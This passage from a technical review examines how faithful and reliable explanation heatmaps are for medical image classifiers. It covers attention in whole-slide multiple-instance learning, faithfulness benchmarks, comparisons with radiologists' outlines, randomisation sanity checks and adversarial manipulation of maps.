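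The weights are a convenient explanation because the model computes them anyway and there is one for each tile. There was also reason to expect them to be meaningful. In classical multiple-instance learning, a slide is positive if at least one tile is positive, so a good model should give the positive tiles high weights. Ilse and colleagues describe the weights as a "proxy" for tile-level scores. In one of their examples, a set of 13 handwritten digits counted as positive if it contained a 9, and the trained network gave high weights to all the nines. On images of colon tissue, the highlighted patches largely matched those with epithelial cells, although the network was trained only on whole-image labels. In both examples, a single kind of patch decides the label, which favours attention as an explanation.

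### Why attention differs from contribution

An attention weight determines how much of a tile enters the average, but not whether the tile raises or lowers the logit. This is easiest to see with a linear classifier, *y* = *c* · *H*, where *c* is a list of learned numbers and the constant term is left out. Each tile then has a class score *s*ₖ = *c* · *h*ₖ, and the logit is Σₖ *a*ₖ*s*ₖ. A tile's contribution is its attention weight times its class score. Here is a slide with three tiles:

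| | Tile A | Tile B | Tile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Class score | −0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Contribution | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.05 |

The logit is 0.35, which gives a probability of 0.59, so the slide is classified as positive. An attention map would show tile A as the brightest, even though tile A lowers the logit. Tile B gets half as much attention as tile A, but its contribution is larger than the total logit.

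A model can reasonably attend to a tile like A, because strong evidence against a diagnosis also belongs in the average. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) makes this point and adds that two tiles with moderate weights may together provide strong evidence. A classifier that chooses between several diagnoses also uses a single set of weights for all of them.

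The most attended tiles also may not be enough to produce the same prediction on their own, and the remaining tiles may produce it without them, as *ReaMIL* (2026) points out. ReaMIL adds a component that learns to select a small set of tiles, and it measures how few tiles are enough. Attention can still help narrow a search, and SCALE uses it to choose tiles.

### Other ways to score tiles

One alternative is to change the model. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, apply the classifier *g* to each weighted embedding before adding up the results:

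*y* = Σₖ *g*(*a*ₖ*h*ₖ)

Each term is exactly what one tile adds to the logit, even if *g* is a complicated network. Javed and colleagues report that accuracy stays similar. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) object in *xMIL* that adding separate terms limits how well a model can use combinations of tiles, which may reduce accuracy on harder tasks. The result is also still a heatmap, which *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) argues gives end users limited insight.

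Hense and colleagues instead adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to existing aggregators. They wanted scores that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and that can depend on the other tiles in the slide. Their method treats the attention weights as constants when it passes relevance back through the weighted average. With the linear classifier above, this gives exactly the contributions in the table.

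In one example, a classifier wrongly called a head and neck tumour negative for human papillomavirus (HPV), an infection that affects prognosis and treatment. The relevance map showed evidence for HPV at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. A pathologist found denser lymphocytes at the border, a known but not universal sign of HPV. The attention map did not separate the two regions. This is only one slide, but it shows how signed scores can help explain a wrong prediction by separating the evidence for and against HPV.

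Integrated gradients works on tiles much as it does on pixels. The usual baseline replaces every embedding with zeros, and a tile's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. An embedding of zeros may not correspond to any real tile, even one showing blank glass, so choosing a baseline is no easier here than for a single image.

*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) proposed methods that only need to run the model on different sets of tiles. "One removed" leaves out one tile at a time and records how much the output falls. In the example, removing tile A raises the remaining weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and the logit from 0.35 to 1.63. Tile A therefore scores −1.28, whereas its contribution was only −0.30. The two differ because tile A also took attention away from tile B, an effect that relevance propagation ignores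 when it holds the weights constant.

For a slide with 13,500 tiles, removing one tile at a time takes 13,500 runs, each on almost the whole slide. If thousands of tiles show the same tumour, they would also all score close to 0, because the others remain when one is removed. The same problem arises when occlusion covers two nodules one at a time.

"Single" does the reverse and runs the model on each tile alone. The tile's attention weight is then 1, so the scores in the example are the class scores, −0.5, +2 and +0.5. Each run is fast because it involves only one tile. The method cannot detect evidence that depends on two kinds of tissue occurring together.

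### A benchmark of slide heatmaps

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, compared six methods: attention, Single, relevance propagation, integrated gradients, gradient times input, and the squared gradient. A random ordering of tiles served as a baseline. They used ten datasets:

- **Classification (four):** detecting metastases in lymph nodes, separating two types of lung cancer, and predicting HPV in head and neck tumours and mutations of the gene TP53 in lung tumours.
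- **Regression (two):** predicting the activity of the gene AURKA and a score for faulty DNA repair, both in breast cancer.
- **Survival (four):** predicting how long patients with breast, kidney, brain or colorectal cancer live.

For each dataset, they trained three kinds of aggregator on embeddings from two foundation models, UNI2 and Virchow2, for a total of 60 settings. One aggregator used the attention formula above. Another used a transformer to update each tile's embedding with information from other tiles before combining them. The third used Mamba, which did this by processing the tiles as a sequence.

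Their test of faithfulness needs no expert annotations. It ranks a slide's tiles by their heatmap scores and removes them in steps of 1%, running the model again after each step. It does this once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up:

faithfulness = average output with lowest removed first − average output with highest removed first

If the map is faithful, removing the highest-scoring tiles first lowers the classifier's output quickly, while removing the lowest-scoring tiles first leaves it high until many tiles are gone.

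The three-tile slide illustrates the measure, assuming that one tile is removed at each step and that an empty slide has a logit of 0. Removing tiles from highest to lowest attention gives logits of 1.63, 0.5 and 0, while removing them from lowest to highest gives 0.33, −0.5 and 0. The attention map's faithfulness score is therefore −0.76, which is worse than a random order would score on average. Ranking the tiles by contribution gives a score of +1.49.

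Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing tiles does not create unnatural inputs the way greying out part of an X-ray can, because the aggregator accepts any number of tiles. This is only partly convincing, because a slide with all its normal tissue removed still has an unusual composition, even though each remaining tile is real. The test may also favour Single, since both measure how the model behaves on small sets of tiles.

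For each slide, the researchers ranked the six methods and the random baseline from 1 (most faithful) to 7. Averaged over all settings, Single had the best mean rank (1.8), followed by relevance propagation (2.1) and integrated gradients (2.8). Attention, gradient times input and the squared gradient formed a weaker group, with mean ranks from 4.4 to 5.9. In pairwise comparisons, the random baseline also belonged to this group.

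The best method depended mainly on the aggregator and the task:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Attention aggregator | Single ranked first |
| Mamba aggregator | Single ranked first, by a clear margin |
| Transformer aggregator | Relevance propagation ranked first |
| Classification | Single and relevance propagation about equal; attention closer to the leaders than elsewhere |
| Regression | Single clearly first |
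| Survival | Single first, by a smaller margin |

The choice of foundation model made little difference. Attention did best on lymph node metastases, where its faithfulness did not differ significantly from that of integrated gradients with either the attention or the Mamba aggregator. Researchers often display attention maps for this task, which resembles the digit example because one kind of tile decides the label. Good-looking attention maps of metastases are therefore a poor guide to how well attention performs on mutations or survival.

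The ranking is strong evidence against using attention as the default explanation because the benchmark covered a range of models and tasks. However, the test checks only the order of the tiles, so it does not show that a tile with twice the score has twice the effect. The benchmark also left out additive models and "one removed".

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a transformer aggregator to predict a gene's total activity in small regions of four breast cancer slides, then compared the heatmaps' tile scores with the activity measured at each location. For the gene FASN, the correlations for Single, relevance propagation and integrated gradients were between 0.54 and 0.78 on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, they ranged from about 0.15 on the worst slide to 0.64. Attention correlated less well for both genes. Agreement supports both the model and the map, but disagreement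 could mean that the map is unfaithful or that the model relies on a shortcut.

The researchers also used relevance maps to look for such shortcuts in an HPV classifier. They took the top-scoring 10% of tiles from each HPV-positive slide, counted each type of cell in them and grouped similar slides. In one group, the tiles had many immune cells inside the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In another, immune cells outside the tumour were prominent, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV tumours often arise there, so the classifier may have been detecting the organ instead of the infection.

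### Testing for rules that combine tissues

A score per tile cannot show whether a classifier needs two tissues together or would accept either one. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, address this by testing how closely a classifier follows a readable rule, such as "tumour AND immune cells". The method has four steps:

1. Assign each tile to a named type, such as tumour or normal tissue.
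2. Run the classifier on every possible combination of types, leaving out all the other tiles.
3. For each rule, write down whether each combination satisfies it (1) or not (0).
4. Calculate the correlation between these ones and zeros and the classifier's outputs.

This correlation is the rule's alignment score for that slide. Suppose the tile types are tumour, mixed (partly tumour) and normal, which gives eight combinations, including the empty one. The rule "tumour OR mixed" is true for six of them. If the classifier returns 0.9 for those six and 0.1 for the other two, the rule's alignment is 1. If it also returns 0.9 for normal tissue alone, the alignment falls to 0.65, and the rule "tumour OR mixed OR normal" now has an alignment of 1.

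Luo and colleagues first checked the method on sets of handwritten digits, where they knew the correct rule. For a classifier trained to detect sets with both a 4 and a 7, "4 AND 7" had a mean alignment of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the next best rule. The method also ranked the correct rule first when that rule was "4 OR 7" and when it was "if 4, then 7".

They then applied it to CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides on which experts have outlined the metastases. Their transformer aggregator separated slides with and without metastases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). They scored 39 rules on each of the 160 slides with metastases and grouped the slides by these scores. In the largest group, with 68 slides, the main rule was the desired one, "tumour OR mixed". Another group consisted almost entirely of slides with large metastases. Its main rule was "NOT normal", meaning that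 normal tissue lowered the output. In a group with mostly small metastases, normal tissue gave a positive result only when mixed tiles were also present.

The last group followed "normal OR mixed", so tissue without any outlined tumour was enough for a positive prediction. To check this, Luo and colleagues copied normal tiles from these slides into 25 slides without metastases, matched to rule out differences in how the slides were made. The prediction changed to positive on 21 of the 25, which is good evidence that something in the tiles drives it. They suspect a shortcut, but the experiment does not identify the cue, and the tiles could also contain tumour cells that the experts missed or real changes in the tissue near a metastasis. The classifier's near-perfect AUROC did not reveal that normal tiles could trigger a positive prediction.

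The evidence is weaker for the method's second use, finding groups of patients. The researchers grouped head and neck tumours by the rules that an HPV classifier followed, and these groups differed slightly more in survival than patients with and without HPV did (p = 0.04 against 0.06). But about 9% of random groupings with the same mix of HPV-positive and HPV-negative patients separated patients by survival at least as well.

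The rules can only include tissue types that the user has defined, and errors in assigning tiles carry over into the results. The number of combinations also doubles with each added type, from 8 for three types to 1,024 for ten.

### Why a map may mark almost everything

Under the classical rule, one tumour tile makes a slide positive, but a slide is negative only if every tile is negative. The evidence for calling a slide negative is therefore spread over the whole slide. Attention spread evenly over 10,000 tiles would give each one a weight of 0.0001.

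The way software draws the map can hide this. Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights of each image so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1:

*a*′ₖ = (*a*ₖ − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

*Attention2Minority* (2023) also scales weights to between 0 and 1 to improve contrast. If the weights on a negative slide range from 0.00009 to 0.00011, a tile with a weight of 0.000105 appears at 0.75 on the colour scale. Large areas can therefore look important even though all the tiles have almost the same weight. Colours also cannot be compared between slides, because each slide has its own scale.

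A statistical test can help separate unusual tiles from those that merely rank high. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) compares each highly attended tile with a similar tile from a normal slide. Using the data to choose which tiles to compare would distort the error rate, so the test corrects for this. On CAMELYON16 slides from one hospital, 57% of the 1,962 attended tiles in slides with large metastases differed significantly from normal tissue. In normal slides, only 3.7% of 297 did, close to the 5% that the test allows by chance. The test can therefore remove many misleading highlights from a negative slide. However, it does not measure how much a tile contributes to the prediction, so a tile with an odd stain could pass without affecting the result.

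If a mutation has a diffuse effect, changing the appearance of the whole tumour, thousands of tiles may each contain a little of the evidence. "Single" then gives them all high scores, "one removed" gives them all scores near 0, and attention divides its total weight of 1 among them. A map that highlights the entire tumour may be perfectly faithful to the model, but it adds little for a pathologist, who could already outline the tumour.

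Classifiers may rely on such spread-out evidence even when they could use the arrangement of the tissue. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) shuffled the positions of the tiles on breast cancer slides while keeping their embeddings the same. This barely changed the accuracy of several aggregators, including a transformer designed to use context. According to Li and Su, models learn the slide's overall mix of tissues first during training because every tile provides information about it, and then have little left to gain from learning the arrangement. A heatmap of such a model can be misleading because it shows the tiles in their original positions. A bright rim around a tumour suggests that the classifier recognised the tumour's edge, but it might make the same prediction if those tiles were scattered across the slide.

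## Whether heatmaps mark the disease and stay the same

If a radiologist outlines a nodule on an X-ray, researchers can check whether a heatmap highlights the same place. Many tests of heatmaps for single images work this way. In others, researchers alter the network or the image and check whether the map changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

### Measuring location

A heatmap gives every pixel a score, whereas an outline only separates the disease from the rest of the image. To compare them, software picks a threshold and keeps the pixels that score above it. The intersection over union (IoU) is then

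IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one area

Suppose the outline covers 40 pixels, the highlighted area covers 60, and they share 20. Together they cover 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference* also reports the share of the outline that is highlighted (here 20/40 = 0.5) and the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the outline (20/60 ≈ 0.33).

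Coarse maps of small lesions have a low IoU even when they highlight the right place. A one-centimetre nodule fills about 3% of a cell in a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, so a map that highlights only the correct cell has an IoU of about 0.03.

The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is a less strict measure: the share of images in which the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. It needs no threshold and ignores the shape of the highlighted area, but large findings are easier to hit by chance. If a finding fills 30% of the image, a random point lands inside it 30% of the time.

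Both measures test plausibility, not faithfulness. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a fracture classifier that relies entirely on the letter R or L at the edge of the X-ray. A method that highlights bones at random would sometimes hit a fracture, so it would outscore a method that correctly highlights the letter. A low score can therefore mean either that the map is wrong about what the classifier used or that the classifier used something outside the outline.

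### Heatmaps against radiologists

The CheXlocalize benchmark, published in 2022, was the first to compare heatmaps with radiologists across many chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three others did the same independently, so the researchers could measure how closely experts' outlines match. The researchers tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion, on networks trained on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Each map explained an ensemble of 30 networks. The main comparison left out findings the classifier had missed, so that its errors did not count against the maps.

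Grad-CAM generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76% lower and the hit rate 66% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). The radiologists' hit rate for consolidation was only 0.51, so Grad-CAM's higher IoU there may be due more to the difficulty of outlining consolidation than to the quality of the maps.

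The maps failed mostly on small findings and on those with complicated shapes. In straight-line fits of IoU against each property of the outline, IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest finding to the largest and fell by 0.43 from the least elongated to the most elongated. Shapes that fill a rectangle poorly also had lower scores. The maps often covered too large an area, crossed anatomical boundaries and merged separate lesions into one patch, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

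A poor heatmap score can be hard to interpret. For example, the classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well (AUROC 0.969), but the maps had a hit rate of only 0.36. Grad-CAM may have blurred a thin tube into its surroundings, or the network may have detected the devices from other signs that the patient was very ill. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the map's errors from the model's.

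They also found that maps matched the outlines better when the classifier was more confident. But the rank correlation across all findings was only 0.29, so a doctor can't assume that a high probability comes with an accurate map.

Results for mammograms are similar. Pesapane and colleagues describe a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues that used boxes drawn by radiologists around the lesions. The hit rate was 0.41 for Grad-CAM, and 0.30 and 0.35 for the related methods Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM. Among cancers that the classifier had correctly identified, the rate was still 0.41 for Grad-CAM and only 0.01 higher for the other two. The maps therefore missed most lesions even when the diagnosis was right. Using boxes also makes a hit easier, since their corners usually contain normal tissue.

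Some methods designed for a particular mammography task have scored higher. Pesapane and colleagues cite another study in which two kinds of map had hit rates of 0.64 and 0.56, though differences in data and annotation prevent a direct comparison. Of the 14 studies in their review, five judged explanations only by whether they looked right, and only two tested explanations on data from another source.

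### Comparison with an average mask

A heatmap can also score well just by highlighting the part of the chest where a disease usually occurs. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) checked for this by averaging the experts' outlines from the training and validation images and using this average mask as the "map" for every patient.

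They used two public sets of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images, some with outlines of a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the other had 14,863 images, some with boxes around pneumonia. They trained two common convolutional networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, and applied eight methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two) and XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them by their integrated gradients.

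They measured how well each map located the disease using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that fall inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the map highlights. The curve covers every highlighting threshold, so they didn't have to choose one. A perfect map scores 1. For each dataset, they also trained a localiser, a network that learns directly from the outlines or boxes.

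| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Trained localiser | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best map) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst map) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average mask, and the other four methods were significantly worse. The localisers beat every heatmap method on both datasets.

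The localisers' lead is unsurprising, because they learned from outlines and the classifiers saw only a label for each image. It supports Arun and colleagues' advice to train a localiser if the goal is to find the disease. The comparison with the average mask is more informative. The mask also came from experts' outlines but contains no information about the individual patient, so a map that cannot beat it is of little use for finding that patient's disease. Such a map may still be faithful to the classifier. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax but lies largely outside the outline, so an accurate map of a classifier that relies on tubes would score badly.

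### Building the map into the classifier

MedicalPatchNet, the classifier that Wienholt and colleagues designed, removes some of this ambiguity. It cuts a 512 by 512 X-ray into 64 squares, called patches, and runs the same small-image network on each one separately. The logit for the whole image is the plain average of the patch logits:

*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*₆₄) / 64

Suppose four patches have a logit of 20 and the other 60 have a logit of −0.5. The average logit is (80 − 30)/64 = 0.78, which gives a probability of 0.69. A map of the patch logits shows exactly how much each patch added or subtracted. This is the same idea as an additive model for whole slides, with every patch weighted equally.

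The design lowered accuracy only slightly. Across the ten CheXlocalize findings, MedicalPatchNet had a mean AUROC of 0.907, against 0.908 for a standard network of the same type that saw the whole image at once. Across all 14 CheXpert labels, MedicalPatchNet scored 0.902 and the standard network 0.911. Pneumonia was the main exception to this close match. Wienholt and colleagues also trained two other classifiers with built-in explanations, which compare parts of an image with learned examples, but neither became usable for the 14 labels.

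The table gives hit rates on CheXlocalize. "Raw" uses the patch logits, and "scaled" multiplies them by the predicted probability. Grad-CAM explains the standard network.

| Finding | Raw | Scaled | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.395 | 0.493 | 0.424 | 0.559 |
| Atelectasis | 0.389 | 0.490 | 0.406 | 0.870 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Consolidation | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.510 |
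| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Widened centre of the chest | 0.320 | 0.419 | 0.392 | 0.957 |
| Lung lesion | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Fluid around the lungs (effusion) | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.308 | 0.718 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The raw map has the highest mean of the automatic methods, but it beats Grad-CAM on only four of the ten findings. Its lead comes mainly from lung lesions, pneumothorax and support devices, and the first two have wide margins of error (for pneumothorax, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 1.00). The scaled map beats Grad-CAM on nine findings. Multiplying every patch in an image by the same probability cannot move the brightest point, so the two versions presumably differ because the software averages maps from shifted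 copies of the image, each with its own probability.

The ranking also depends on the measure. When Wienholt and colleagues calculated IoU only for correctly detected findings, MedicalPatchNet's better version scored 0.168 and Grad-CAM scored 0.227. When they included missed findings and false alarms, MedicalPatchNet scored higher, with 0.069 against Grad-CAM's 0.052. They consider the second calculation more relevant to clinical use because it penalises maps that highlight healthy areas.

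MedicalPatchNet's most useful result may be that it still falls far short of the radiologists. Its patch logits show exactly what each patch contributed, so an unfaithful map can't explain all its misses. Some must come from the patch size, the way the experts drew the outlines, or evidence they didn't outline. In Wienholt and colleagues' example of an enlarged heart, radiologists mark the whole organ, but a classifier may need only its edges. In another case, MedicalPatchNet wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax and its map traced a chest tube. That map would fail a location test, though it correctly showed that the model was relying on the tube as a shortcut.

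The map is exact only down to the level of patches, so it doesn't show which feature inside a patch mattered. A shortcut that affects the whole image, such as one manufacturer's contrast settings, would raise the scores of all the patches together. The classifier also can't combine evidence, such as an enlarged heart and cloudiness in both lungs, from distant patches.

### Randomising the network

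In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require outlines of the disease. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. If the map looks the same afterward, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

In the main version of their first test, they randomised the network's layers one at a time, starting from the output, until nothing learned remained, and computed a new map at each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

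The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. People often expect to see evidence at edges, so such a map can look convincing for any network.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. When they ignored the signs, the maps from before and after were still similar, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the brightness of the image, which helps explain why the outline stayed visible. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*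 (2023) also describes cases where a numerical measure distinguished maps that looked very similar.

Later researchers disputed how much the randomisation test proves. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noted that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did poorly on this test, but were substantially better than gradient methods at predicting how the output would change when parts of the image were hidden.

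They trace part of the contradiction to how researchers compare maps. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. For a small patch of two maps, A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2*μ*_A *μ*_B + *C*₁) / (*μ*_A² + *μ*_B² + *C*₁)] × [(2*σ*_AB + *C*₂) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*₂)]

Here *μ* is a map's average score in the patch, *σ*² is its variance, *σ*_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants. If the two maps are independent noise, their covariance is about 0, and so is the SSIM. A method that ignored the network and drew random speckles would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradient maps are speckled, so some of their success may come from noise.

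Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't use it, so the map should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer left the new logits clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

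Other objections concern the task. When each image has one central object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object, so the choice of image can make a method look insensitive to the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained two networks to recognise different objects, so a good map should highlight a different place for each network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test.

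These objections make the test less useful for ranking methods, and a pass alone is very weak evidence for a method. A clear failure still matters when every layer is randomized, because the objection about intact lower layers no longer applies and a map that stays the same mostly reflects the input image.

Arun and colleagues ran the test on their chest X-ray networks. A method passed if its maps from the trained network and the fully randomized network were less similar than its maps of two different patients. For pneumothorax, only Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed. For pneumonia, every method passed except integrated gradients and XRAI.

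Several of these results depend on tiny differences. On the pneumothorax images, Grad-CAM passed with a similarity of 0.430 against a limit of 0.435, and the plain gradient failed with 0.250 against 0.239. Both gaps are far smaller than the variation between images. Guided backpropagation passed on both sets, although it had failed in the original study, and it fell below the limit only when the last layer became random. XRAI failed much more clearly, with 0.814 against 0.631.

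On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients matched the experts' boxes better when the network had random weights than when it was trained. For these two methods, agreement with the boxes is therefore no evidence that the network had learned anything about pneumonia. This result does not depend on a measure of similarity between heatmaps.

### Training the network again

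To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained InceptionV3 twice from different random starting points and compared the two networks' maps of the same images. To test reproducibility, they compared maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. They counted an average SSIM above 0.5 as a pass. The table combines these results with those from the earlier tests, giving pneumothorax first and pneumonia second.

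| Method | Beats average mask | Changes with random weights | Similar after retraining | Similar in another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| SmoothGrad | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Integrated gradients | No / no | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Grad-CAM | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
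| Guided backpropagation | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No / no | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | No / yes |
| XRAI | Yes / yes | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes |

No method passed every test. After retraining, the similarity (SSIM) for pneumothorax ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, compared with 0.976 for two separately trained localisers. The threshold of 0.5 is only the midpoint of the scale, so passing or failing is a rough guide. SSIM also favours smooth maps, because two speckled maps can highlight the same lung and still differ at almost every pixel.

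On the pneumothorax images, XRAI's maps from a trained and a random network were more alike (0.814) than its maps from two trained networks (0.643). Much of its stability must therefore come from the way it divides the image into regions, which doesn't depend on the network. XRAI looks like the best method only when each test is considered separately, because a heatmap can be perfectly stable without depending on the classifier.

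Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, also used four criteria of trustworthiness, this time for classifiers of musculoskeletal images. Five methods, including integrated gradients and XRAI, passed the sensitivity test, but again none met all four criteria.

### Changes too faint to see

Maps can also change when the network stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues showing that an attacker can manipulate a map. The attacker usually uses software to search for a faint pattern that, when added to the image, changes the map as much as possible without changing the prediction.

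A function with one input shows why this can work on gradients:

*f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(100*x*)

The function *x* + sin(100*x*)/100 has gradient 1 + cos(100*x*). At *x* = 0, the output is 0 and the gradient is 2. At *x* = 0.0314, the output is 0.0314 and the gradient is 0. The sine term changes the output by at most 0.01, but it makes the gradient swing between 0 and 2. In an image with thousands of pixels, an attacker has thousands of such slopes to work with. The gradient map gives the true slope at both points, but the slope is a poor guide to what produced the output.

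In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI, on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. For each altered image, they measured how much the prediction and the map had changed, then computed the correlation between the two changes. A correlation of 1 would mean that large changes in the map always accompany large changes in the prediction.

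They altered the images in two ways. Some alterations aimed to change the prediction, to see whether the map would change too. On the chest X-rays, the best method reached a correlation of only 0.25. Others aimed to change the map, to see whether the prediction would change too, and here the best correlation was 0.12. Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 45% of the time.

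The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without access to its internal workings. They lowered its AUROC by 8.6% while its maps stayed the same. For a doctor, this may be worse than a map that changes erratically, since a familiar-looking map gives no sign that the prediction is wrong.

These alterations are worst cases because software searched for them. They show that a map and a prediction can change independently, but not how often this happens with ordinary differences in exposure or patient position.

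### Separating an unstable map from a changed model

When a map changes between two seemingly identical images but the network's output stays the same, the map is usually at fault. After retraining, though, a different map may reflect a change in the network itself. Arun and colleagues' two pneumonia networks had nearly the same AUROC (0.936 and 0.940), but one could be relying on a chest tube and the other on the edge of the lung. They say that explanations don't have to agree across models.

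Editing the image can help show whether two heatmaps differ because the networks use different evidence or because one map is wrong. Suppose two networks both return a probability of 0.90 for a pneumothorax, but one map highlights the chest tube and the other highlights the edge of the lung. A researcher covers the tube, and the first network's probability falls to 0.40 while the second's stays at 0.88. Covering the edge has the opposite effect. In that case, both maps are right and the networks use different evidence. If both probabilities fall when the tube is covered and neither changes when the edge is covered, the networks use the same evidence and the second map is wrong.

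Any edit might change a network's output, so the researcher also needs a comparison with irrelevant edits. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes such a comparison for X-rays edited by hand. The researchers made *n* random changes to the image and counted how many, *r*, changed the output more than the edit of interest did. The p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). If none of 99 random changes has a larger effect, the p-value is 1/100 = 0.01. Deletion and insertion tests apply the same principle to whole heatmaps by removing or restoring pixels in order of their scores.

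Averaging over several networks gives steadier maps but doesn't show what any one network relies on. In CheXlocalize, the ensemble's maps matched the radiologists' outlines better than the best single network's maps did for all ten findings, as measured by IoU. But an ensemble's map explains the average output, so if half of the networks rely on the tube and half on the lung, it will highlight both. A hospital that runs only one of the networks won't know which of the two its network relies on.

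## Whether heatmaps show what the classifier used

Researchers usually test a heatmap's faithfulness by removing parts of the image in order of their scores and recording how the prediction changes. In other tests, they plant a shortcut in the training data so they know what a faithful map should highlight.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two widely used measures in *RISE* (2018). The first, deletion, has four steps:

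1. Rank the regions of the image by their heatmap scores.
2. Record the classifier's probability for the intact image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked region with a filler, such as black, and run the classifier again. Repeat with the next region until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.9, and a heatmap ranks the X-ray's four regions A, B, C, D, from most to least important. Removing them one by one in that order lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under this curve, called the deletion score, is 0.30. Removing them in the opposite order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and a score of 0.70. A lower score is better because it means the probability fell sooner as the top-ranked regions were removed.

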